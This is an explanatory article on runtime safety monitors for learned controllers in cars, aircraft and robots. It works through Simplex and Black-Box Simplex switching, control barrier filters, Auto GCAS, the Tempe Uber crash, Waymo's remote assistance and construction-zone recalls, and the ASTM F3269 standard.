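# Safety monitors for AI systems: fallback triggers, human supervisors and flawed monitors

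## The parts of a monitored AI system

A safety monitor is a device, program or person that checks an automated system while it runs and starts a safer course of action when the system's decision or situation looks dangerous. Engineers built monitors long before they built neural networks. A nuclear power station, for example, has a protection system, separate from its everyday controls, that shuts the reactor down if temperature or pressure leaves the permitted range. Engineers in fault-tolerant computing, who try to keep a system safe after part of it fails, built similar checkers for software. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list several names for these monitors, including safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag and emergency layer.

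Older monitors use rules that a person can write down. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers turn this safety objective into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to whatever its laser senses. The rule is short, and the laser directly measures the distance used in it.

A learned component, such as a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, doesn't allow this kind of checking. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions in which the component must work. Without a specification there is little to verify the network against, and no test programme can cover every possible camera image. Proving a network's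 properties mathematically is also difficult. Even for simple properties the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, judge that the available techniques still cannot handle the large networks in self-driving software. Any proof also depends on assumptions made at design time, which conditions in operation can break. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for continuing checks during operation.

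Retraining a network makes the problem worse because it produces a new component, while the developer's existing evidence is about the old one. US weapons policy requires a weapon to be tested again after a change to its operating state, including a change that comes from machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Errors in learned perception are also hard to see from outside. A failed pump loses pressure, but a network that has missed a pedestrian still outputs a list of objects, often with high confidence scores, and everything downstream carries on as normal. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional monitors often assumed the system's perception was correct and checked only the decision that followed from it. When perception is learned, it needs to be checked too.

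### From decision to fallback

The primary system is the AI system that does the task. It proposes an action, such as keeping the current speed or turning the wheel two degrees. The monitor checks the proposal, or the situation, against a condition called the trigger. The action goes through unless the trigger is met, in which case a fallback takes over. The fallback may be a stop, a simpler controller, a restricted mode or a person. A gate is a monitor that must approve every action before the system takes it. Other monitors let actions through by default and intervene only on an alarm. A demand is an occasion when the monitor should act.

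The fallback has to lead somewhere, and that somewhere is the safe state. For a car it is usually standing still out of the traffic; an aircraft in flight has nothing so convenient. Bansal and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, give a definition precise enough to reason with. Let $S(x)$ be the set of actions that satisfy the safety constraints when the system is in state $x$. They then assume:

- The monitor's test is sound: if it approves action $a$ in state $x$, then $a$ really is in $S(x)$.
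- There is a region of states, $X^S$, in which the fallback always has a safe action available, and that action leads to another state inside $X^S$. The system starts inside this region.
- The monitor is working within the conditions for which its designers established the other two assumptions.

It follows that every action the system carries out is safe, since each one has either passed a sound test or come from the fallback. The proof is short because the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. If a monitor approves a dangerous action, it is not sound, and the theorem no longer guarantees safety. The assumptions also don't limit needless alarms. A monitor that rejected every action would satisfy them, but a car with that monitor would never drive.

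### A car at 50 km/h

One example is a passenger car driving on a city street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Its primary system is a learned controller that works from camera images. Its monitor is a separate braking unit with its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The monitor detects solid objects and their distance but does not try to identify them. A remote operator in an office can reach the car over the mobile network.

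Researchers have built and simulated a similar design. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) paired Baidu's Apollo driving software with a lidar checker that uses a classical geometric algorithm. This follows the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller backs up a capable but unverified one. They showed that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle under a condition of the form $y \ge ax + b$, where $y$ is the obstacle's height, $x$ is its distance, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the lidar. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be guaranteed.

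That bound sets a speed limit. For obstacles at least 0.75 metres high and braking at 7.5 m/s², the researchers' simulated car could travel at up to 17.7 m/s (about 64 km/h) and still stop for any stationary obstacle that the driving software had missed. Braking from that speed takes about 21 metres, which implies reliable detection at about that distance.

With these figures, the car at 50 km/h takes 12.9 metres to stop when braking at 7.5 m/s². If another 0.3 seconds pass between an obstacle meeting the trigger and the brakes reaching full force, the car travels a further 4.2 metres, for a total of about 17 metres. Suppose the trigger is an obstacle on the car's planned path, less than 20 metres away, for which the controller is not already braking. The fallback is full braking, and the safe state is a stationary car, which then sends the remote operator a request for help.

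### What can happen when the monitor decides

Most of the time nothing happens, and rightly so. The interesting cases are the ones where the controller or the monitor gets something wrong.

Suppose a white trailer stands across the street and the controller's network fails to detect it, but the lidar returns show a large object. The monitor brakes at 20 metres, and the car stops about three metres short of the trailer. This intervention is correct, and the situation is realistic. Bansal and colleagues (2022) listed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports in which automated driving or driver-assistance software was in control. In three of them, the software failed to detect a large object in the vehicle's path, and in one of those three the object was a white semi-trailer. In the fourth, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and then disregarded the person.

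Suppose that a person, at most 30 centimetres high, is lying in the road. The controller misses the person, and so does the monitor, because its lidar is not guaranteed to detect so low an object at 20 metres. This is a missed detection, because there was a demand and the monitor did not respond. Two systems with different sensors have failed on the same occasion. If a single condition had defeated both, this would have been a common-cause failure. The monitor's log will show an uneventful drive, so anyone counting such misses needs another source.

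A false alarm occurs when the monitor acts unnecessarily. For example, the lidar picks up reflections from steam rising from a grating, and the car brakes hard on a clear road with a van close behind. Researchers disagree about how much of this to expect from a lidar monitor. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a laser is not enough for emergency braking, because a car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down a little for a moving vehicle, and a laser reading doesn't distinguish the two. Bansal and colleagues had argued the contrary in 2022, saying that a car can avoid collisions if it has the combined space that all the obstacles occupy, without labels. They are right about collisions, but they concede in their 2026 paper that the earlier design can degrade driving substantially even when the learned software is working properly, which is roughly what Ferreira and colleagues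 were worried about.

A correct alarm can also come too late. For example, a child steps out from between parked vans 10 metres ahead of a car. The time budget, which is the time from the start of the danger to the harm, is 0.7 seconds. The monitor reacts as designed, but the car needs 17 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 37 km/h. The alarm is still useful because braking removes nearly half of the car's kinetic energy before the impact.

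The best-documented late alarm is from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road in March 2018. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US federal accident investigator, reconstructs the last seconds. The car's radar registered her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change discarded the history of her movement, so the software repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator in the driver's seat took the wheel almost at the moment of collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

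The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking, which acted as a separate monitor, but engaging Uber's software switched it off. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank two competing commands. After the crash Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking active. It told investigators that false alarms had not increased, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

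The crash also shows how much depends on the exact trigger. The 2022 lidar checker brakes only for obstacles that are missing from the driving software's own list. Uber's software had an object on its list but wrongly predicted where it was going, so a monitor that only compared lists might well not have triggered in Tempe. This is why the trigger for the car at 50 km/h checks whether the controller is braking, not whether it has detected the obstacle.

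### Where the person stands

Descriptions of monitored systems usually define people's roles relative to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Some systems run with nobody watching.

A pilot using the AMRAAM air-to-air missile identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and decides to launch. The missile then finds the target with its own radar and steers itself. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, uses this example to show that whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which steps the loop includes, since the pilot decides to launch but does not control the guidance that follows. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses target selection as the test, and counts "fire and forget"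 missiles as human in the loop because an operator chose what they attack. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), allows the weapon to select the target itself so long as it uses force only on a human command. The directive's wording may soon change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

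Uber's test car had a human on the loop, an operator whose job was to oversee the software and the road. The operator could take control at once by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. Uber's design made this person the main defence in an emergency, but the evidence on whether people can do such a job reliably is discouraging.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the remote staff for its driverless taxis answer questions from the driving software but do not continuously monitor the cars. The software can reject their answers. About 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). By contrast, Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves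 at up to 10 mph, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found.

The remote operator of the car at 50 km/h works the way Waymo's do. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. Even at the lower figure, a message and its reply take 0.3 seconds, and the car covers four metres in that time, before allowing any time for the operator to think. So there is no human in or on the braking loop. The operator advises the car on how to get going again after it has stopped. That advice can also be wrong. The Markey report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

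### Four questions about any monitor

A monitor's usefulness depends first on what it can measure. A lidar can measure how far away an object is, such as 20 metres, but not whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that a monitor may be unable to measure a property on the road even if engineers have proved it at design time.

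Any measure of how often a monitor is wrong has to cover both misses and false alarms, because an engineer can nearly always reduce one by accepting more of the other. The timing of the misses also matters, because a monitor that fails on the same occasions as the primary system adds very little, even if its average error rate is low.

Whether a monitor is fast enough depends on the situation. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 51 metres for braking alone, so a monitor that reliably detects obstacles at 21 metres cannot prevent a collision, even if it could at a lower speed.

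For vehicles and aircraft that depend on learned vision, Ferreira and colleagues found that the usual response to a monitor's alarm is either to hand control back to a human or to brake. Handing over control is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. Most of the research they surveyed had the monitor raise a flag but did not specify what the system should do next.

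## Choosing where the monitor sits and what it may do

The least a monitor can do is raise an alarm, but that isn't enough when the person it warns can't respond. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning and three radio calls from his instructor, who was watching from another jet, failed to rouse him. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), recently added to the jets, then took the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

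Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the incident to introduce run-time assurance, in which a mechanism between the primary system and the machine corrects unsafe commands during operation. They describe it with two signals. The primary system, which in the F-16 was the pilot, produces a desired command $u_{des}$. The mechanism reads that command and the machine's current state $x$, and outputs the command that the machine carries out, $u_{act}$. It should keep the machine safe and, as far as safety allows, keep $u_{act}$ close to $u_{des}$. A monitor's power comes down to the values of $u_{act}$ that it can produce:

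- An adviser leaves $u_{act} = u_{des}$ and sends a warning to somebody else.
- A gate passes $u_{des}$ or passes nothing.
- A switch passes either $u_{des}$ or the command of a fallback controller, $u_b$.
- A filter can pass any command within the machine's limits, and picks a safe one close to $u_{des}$.

Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term run-time assurance for mechanisms that can change a command, so mechanisms that only give advice don't count. Its main attraction is that the guarantee doesn't depend on what is inside the primary system, so a developer can retrain a network there without repeating the proof.

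The guarantee depends on a careful definition of "safe". A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which a controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. The monitor has to act before the car leaves the safe set, because by the time the car leaves the constraint set, it has already crashed.

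### Advice and approval

An advisory monitor reads the sensors, and perhaps the primary system's output, but stands outside the path from controller to brakes. If it misses a danger, the machine is no worse off than without a monitor, though a needless warning distracts somebody. The designer has to trust the recipient more than the monitor, because the recipient must be awake, believe the warning and have time to act. The F-16's pilot was unconscious, and in Tempe the alert came too late for the operator to act.

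The same detection can trigger either a warning or an automatic action. In the NASA drone flight tests that Ancel (2024) describes, the monitoring ran independently of the unassured autopilot, and a contingency manoeuvre could start automatically or through the pilot. A designer who is unsure of a new monitor can limit it to warnings at first and let it act automatically later.

A gate stands in the command path, like the interlock that keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift is moving. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar gate for two delivery robots on a five-by-five grid. A monitor checks the next few waypoints of each robot's plan, and if the plan would take the robot off the grid, the robot abandons it and skips to the next destination. In a companion test with a simulated drone, the monitor was more cautious when it checked two waypoints ahead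 instead of one. This kept the drone farther from the walls but left it less space to use.

A gate works only if its test is sound, no command can bypass it, and refusing a command is itself safe. People tend to forget the last condition. A lift can safely keep its doors closed, but a car at 50 km/h that receives no steering command travels another 14 metres every second in whatever direction its wheels point. Gates suit separate actions that can wait, such as a car pulling out again after an emergency stop, but are poorly suited to continuous control. The designer must also decide whether a broken gate should block every command, which halts the system, or let every command through, which removes the protection.

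### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

When a machine can't just wait, the monitor needs a command to replace the one it rejected. The Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity", provides one by pairing an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified with a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe within stated limits. The baseline controller does the job less well, or merely stops the machine. A decision module chooses which controller is in charge.

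Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain those limits with a small rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a_{max}$, the rover stops in a distance

$$d_{br}(v) = \frac{v^2}{2a_{max}}.$$

The baseline can prevent a collision only if it takes over while this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The states that meet the condition form its recoverable region. At each tick of the control clock, Simplex then works as follows:

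1. The advanced controller reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the machine would be one tick later if it carried out the command.
3. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the command goes through.
4. If it isn't, the decision module discards the command and hands control to the baseline, which is still able to recover because the machine has not yet left the region.

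The switch therefore happens before the dangerous command takes effect. Phan and colleagues list three ways to carry out step 2. The designer can shrink the recoverable region by the farthest the state could move in one tick, and have the decision module switch whenever the state leaves the smaller region. If the machine behaves predictably, the module can instead simulate one tick and switch if the resulting state lies outside the recoverable region. If it doesn't, the module can compute every state the machine might reach in that tick and switch if any lies outside.

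For the car at 50 km/h, the baseline is full braking, which stops the car in about 17 metres, including the delay. The decision module checks every tenth of a second, and the car travels another 1.4 metres between checks, so the module must switch to braking while at least 18.5 metres remain. The 20-metre trigger satisfies the Simplex rule with only 1.5 metres to spare.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. The student can drive erratically as long as the instructor can step in. Nobody needs to trust the student, but safety depends on the instructor's eyesight, judgement and brakes, which correspond to the sensors, the decision module and the baseline controller. If the decision module switches too late, the baseline controller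 cannot recover. Switching without cause can also be dangerous, because the car can be hit from behind.

A monitor that can take over can also cause accidents, so the designers of Auto GCAS required it, in order of precedence, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, which puts the system's purpose last, was critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. It also must not act during refuelling in the air, and the pilot can interrupt it. To avoid interfering, it must not act during a landing.

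The designers also had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. If Auto GCAS acts later than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system isn't interrupting anyone.

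### Giving control back

In the original Simplex designs, once the system switched to the baseline, it stayed there until somebody re-enabled the advanced controller by hand. That is tolerable in a laboratory experiment, but a delivery robot that stops permanently at its first mistake is of little use.

If the monitor hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, the advanced controller may repeat its mistake at once, and the machine will keep switching between the two controllers. The usual solution is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. In tests on a one-tenth-scale racing car, Musau and colleagues returned control only after the learned controller had proposed safe commands for 25 control periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds. Phan and colleagues' rover uses distance. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, it switches to the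 baseline controller when the nearest obstacle is about 0.41 metres away, and switches back to the learned controller only when the gap has grown to 0.81 metres.

Phan and colleagues go further and use the interruption to improve the learned controller. While the baseline controller is in control, the neural network keeps proposing commands, which are not executed. A simulation computes what each command would have done, and a training algorithm updates the network, heavily penalizing every command that would have triggered the switch.

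The researchers tried this in simulation with the rover, which had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The decision module stepped in during 456 of 10,000 runs, and the baseline controlled the rover for 70,974 time steps, each of which gave the network one update. They then tested the network from 1,000 starting points, without any protection. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards, and the number of runs in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training gave a smaller improvement, apparently because retraining concentrates on situations that the rover gets into.

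The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the course. Eight failures in 1,000 runs is also far too many for a vehicle that operates near people. The switch activates less often after retraining, but the rover still depends on it for safety.

A side experiment on balancing a pendulum upright is relevant to training a system with a monitor already in place. In one version, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command, the baseline's safe command replaced it and served as the training example. Networks trained this way later proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for the bad command did so in none. Apparently, a monitor that corrects a network's mistakes during training without penalizing them can leave the network with no incentive to stop making them.

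### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

Simplex needs a baseline controller that somebody has proved safe. This proof is manageable for a car that can brake to a halt, but it may be too hard for anyone to produce for a group of fast aircraft, which can't stop and can turn into each other's paths. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their decision module checks whether the particular plan it receives is safe, not whether the baseline is a good controller.

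The advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline builds a sequence of commands that begins with it and ends in a behavior that can continue indefinitely. For example, a car might stop at the side of the road, or aircraft might fly in circles that don't cross. The decision module simulates the whole sequence from the current state. If no step breaks a safety rule, the module stores the sequence in place of the old one, and the machine carries out the first command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the previously stored sequence.

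The system is provably safe because it starts with a stored safe sequence and the decision module only ever replaces one safe sequence with another, so a safe sequence is always available. This holds even if both controllers are wrong at the same time. However, a decision module that refused every new plan would also satisfy the guarantee, just as a monitor that rejects every action is sound. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and both the baseline and the decision module are as good as they can be.

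The researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that start around a circle and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The baseline consisted of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The researchers deliberately used it outside its intended role, since most analysis of that system had covered encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15. In a four-aircraft case where the networks alone were safe, they kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and so left them closer to their intended courses.

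A half-foot margin between fighter jets is meaningful only in a simulation where the same equations govern both the aircraft and the checker's model of them. With this architecture, we have to trust that model instead of the baseline. Mehmood and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the model by computing every state the machine might reach, which took about two milliseconds for seven simple robots. The computation is much harder for the F-16s. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor would need about eight seconds to look 30 seconds ahead for 15 aircraft, and the system chooses a new command every two seconds. A late computation doesn't break the guarantee, but if computations are often late, the aircraft will spend much of their flight following old plans.

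The car at 50 km/h gains little from this design in town, where full braking is a simple baseline. It would gain more on a motorway, where the better fallback is to cross a lane and stop on the shoulder. No one can prove in advance that this manoeuvre will always be available, but a decision module can check whether it is available at a given moment if its model includes what the other drivers may do.

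### Altering the command

A switch offers two choices, and moving between them can be abrupt. Passengers notice when a car can intervene only by braking with full force. Frequent switching also wears out brakes and motors. A filter avoids these problems by starting earlier and changing the command only as much as safety requires.

The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ that is zero on the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. Suppose that the machine's state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes what the machine does by itself and $g$ describes the effect of the command $u$. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

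$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

The first two terms sum to the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there. The inequality therefore lets the machine's safety margin shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as the machine approaches the edge of the safe set. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter selects the one nearest to $u_{des}$.

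Hobbs and colleagues work through the case of a vehicle driving straight at a wall. The wall is at position zero, the vehicle is at $x_1 < 0$ with speed $x_2$, and its acceleration $u$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. Their barrier function is $h = -2x_1 - x_2^2$, and the inequality becomes

$$-2x_2(1+u) + \alpha(-2x_1 - x_2^2) \ge 0.$$

When $h$ reaches zero while the vehicle is still moving towards the wall, only $u = -1$, full braking, satisfies it.

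In the units of the car at 50 km/h, let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed, $a$ the acceleration and $b$ the hardest braking, 7.5 m/s². A convenient barrier function is $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully now. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where the designer picks the number $\gamma$, the inequality says that

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

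If the controller fails to detect the wall and proposes to hold its speed, a filter with $\gamma = 1$ per second leaves the command unchanged until the wall is 26.8 metres away, then brakes gently at first and harder as the gap closes. With $\gamma = 5$ per second, the filter does not intervene until the wall is 15.6 metres away, and it brakes much more sharply.

Neither setting suits the car as it stands. Smooth braking requires a longer detection range than an emergency stop, and the lidar monitor described earlier can guarantee detection only to about 21 metres, so the gentle filter would often have to start late and with a jolt. The sharp filter starts too late because the formula ignores the 0.3-second delay and the car actually needs 17 metres to stop.

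Most of the difficulty lies in choosing $h$. The distance to the wall doesn't work because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later, so the command drops out of the inequality and the filter has nothing to adjust. The designer must also prove that every safe state has at least one available command that passes the test. Full braking always passes in the wall example, but there may be no such simple answer with several moving obstacles and a steering wheel. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the key challenge. Mehmood and colleagues object that the filter's optimisation may have no solution at some moment during operation, when there is no stored plan to fall back on. This objection applies to filters whose designers skipped the proof, which may be many of them in complicated settings.

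A filter requires more trust than a switch because it can send commands that neither the primary system nor a tested fallback would have produced. An error in its model can also distort ordinary driving a little at a time, even when there is no emergency. Both designs depend on the braking deceleration they assume. On a wet road where the car can manage only 5 m/s², braking alone takes 19.3 metres instead of 12.9, so a monitor that uses the dry-road figure will classify some states as recoverable when the car will in fact hit the wall.

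### What the checker must be

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, calls the division of labour behind these designs doer/checker. The doer performs the task and can be as complicated as its developers like. The checker tests what the doer produces and has the authority to stop it. Engineers build the checker to the integrity the hazard requires, where integrity means the degree of confidence that it will do its safety job. If a wrong steering command can kill someone, the checker has to meet the standard for parts whose failure can kill. The doer must not be able to disable the checker. The checker's own failures must also be detected, because a checker that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no problems.

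*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards body ASTM, turns this into requirements for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. The doer, which the standard calls the complex function, can be almost anything, including a neural network or a commercial part with no history of use in aviation. Four other parts need evidence of rigorous development: an input manager that validates incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and at least one recovery function. As in the doer/checker rule, the required rigour depends on the hazard that a failure of the complex function would cause.

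ASTM requires the switch to ensure that the aircraft always has exactly one source of commands. The Uber car that crashed in Tempe had no such arrangement, which is one reason Volvo's emergency braking was off. ASTM also tells designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well.

The standard defines coverage as a region of operation, which differs from the share of dangerous failures that a monitor averts. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which the monitors reliably detect misbehaviour and $D_{RF}$ the set in which the recovery functions reliably work, then

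$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M,$$

and designers may use the system only inside the overlap. A superb detector adds nothing where there is no working recovery. For the car with the lidar monitor, 50 km/h is inside the overlap and 100 km/h is outside it.

A person may serve as the complex function, as the pilot does with Auto GCAS, or as a recovery function. The standard requires a recovery function to have its output ready when it is selected, which is hard for a person to do. The network delay alone prevents the car's remote operator from meeting this requirement.

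ASTM lists the standard's 2021 edition, which replaced one from 2017, as active. This edition makes the complex function easier to upgrade after certification. Hobbs and colleagues say that it also makes it possible to use filters, though its text still describes a switch between separate sources. When its drafters finished, no aviation authority had accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, so following the standard does not by itself amount to approval.

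### A taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, and three research partners based a demonstration on the 2017 edition. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that steers along a runway or taxiway using a neural network, which estimates the centreline's position from camera images. According to Collins Aerospace, the team used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform under an autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

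Three monitors each estimated how far the aircraft had strayed from the centreline. The preferred one used GPS velocity. The second used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and took over if GPS was missing or less accurate. The third added up acceleration measurements, and was used when the other two were unavailable. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager turned it into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

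The "slow" command is useful because a monitor that could only halt the aircraft would leave it standing on a runway whenever the estimates became uncertain, which is also dangerous. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, but it had the smaller role of helping the aircraft return to normal speed after an intervention.

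To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors stepped in and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but the planted defects were rather obvious and Cofer gives no rate of missed or needless interventions, so it doesn't show how often the parts would fail.

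The aircraft still needs the network, even though a GPS estimate is good enough for the monitor to overrule it, because steering smoothly down the middle takes a more precise estimate than noticing that the aircraft is heading for the edge. The case for doer/checker is weaker where the monitor's job isn't easier than the network's. Cofer himself warns that it may not always be possible to build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component.

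### Matching the arrangement to the task

The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the AI's action, what fallback exists and how long the action can wait. If several arrangements would work, the one that gives the monitor less power is usually better, because the monitor's mistakes will do less damage.

| Is the action reversible? | Is there a verified fallback? | Is there time to wait for approval? | Arrangement | Example |
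|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Yes | Advise | A delivery robot's choice of route |
| No | Not needed if waiting is safe | Yes | Gate | A stopped car pulling back into traffic |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | Switch under the Simplex rule | The car at 50 km/h with an obstacle ahead |
| Yes or no | Yes, with an accurate model and a proven barrier function | No | Filter | A car closing gradually on slower traffic |
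| Yes or no | No, but a trusted model can check each plan in time | No | Black-Box Simplex | Several aircraft crossing paths |
| Yes | No | No | Advise, and limit how much the system does before a person reviews it | A machine sorting parcels |
| No | No | No | None: slow the system or narrow its operating conditions until another row applies | A car at 100 km/h that detects obstacles at 21 metres |

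## Choosing what the monitor watches and when it raises an alarm

The braking monitor in the car at 50 km/h watches a simple signal, the distance to an obstacle. Many learned components have no such direct signal. When an aircraft lands by camera, a network has to find the runway in each image, and the aircraft may have no other instrument that can confirm the result. In that case, the monitor has to rely on indirect signs that the network is likely to be wrong.

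Dario and colleagues sort these signs into three kinds. The aircraft may have left its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which engineers designed the system to work. The image may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data. Or the network's internal values or output may resemble those that accompany mistakes. A monitor can check the conditions and the image before the network runs, but it can check internal values or output only once the network has produced them. Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a network that finds runways, so the three can be compared on the same task.

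### A rule about position

The runway network's operational design domain includes a cone of airspace leading down to the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a path that slopes down at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and strays no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its roll, pitch and yaw must also stay within limits. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors can supply all of these values. If any value is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the network sees it, a rule simple enough for engineers to verify and certify.

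The rule covers only part of the domain's definition, which also requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view of the runway. Dario and colleagues could not check the weather or the light because their data set didn't record them, so an aircraft on a perfect approach in thick fog would still satisfy the rule. The network can also misplace the runway on a clear day when the aircraft is in the middle of the cone, and no rule about position will catch that error.

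Even some of the training data may fall outside the domain. When Dario and colleagues applied the cone to the 12,212 training images, only about 64% were inside it. They discarded the others before training the network.

### Closures that Waymo's cars did not recognize

A car's position is easy to check because satellites supply it. But a lane closure may be marked only by a few cones and a sign, so the car has to recognize it, perhaps with the same perception software it uses to drive.

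NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to the US road-safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which a Waymo robotaxi did not recognize signs closing a ramp and drove past them into a planned construction zone. In May, seven of the company's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's possible causes for the May events were that the software had failed to recognize the zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A better signal would help with the first cause but would do little for a car that had recognized the zone and driven in anyway.

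Waymo updated its software in June to recognize construction zones better and to slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones, which gives the cars some protection that doesn't depend on reading a sign. It resumed freeway driving on June 25.

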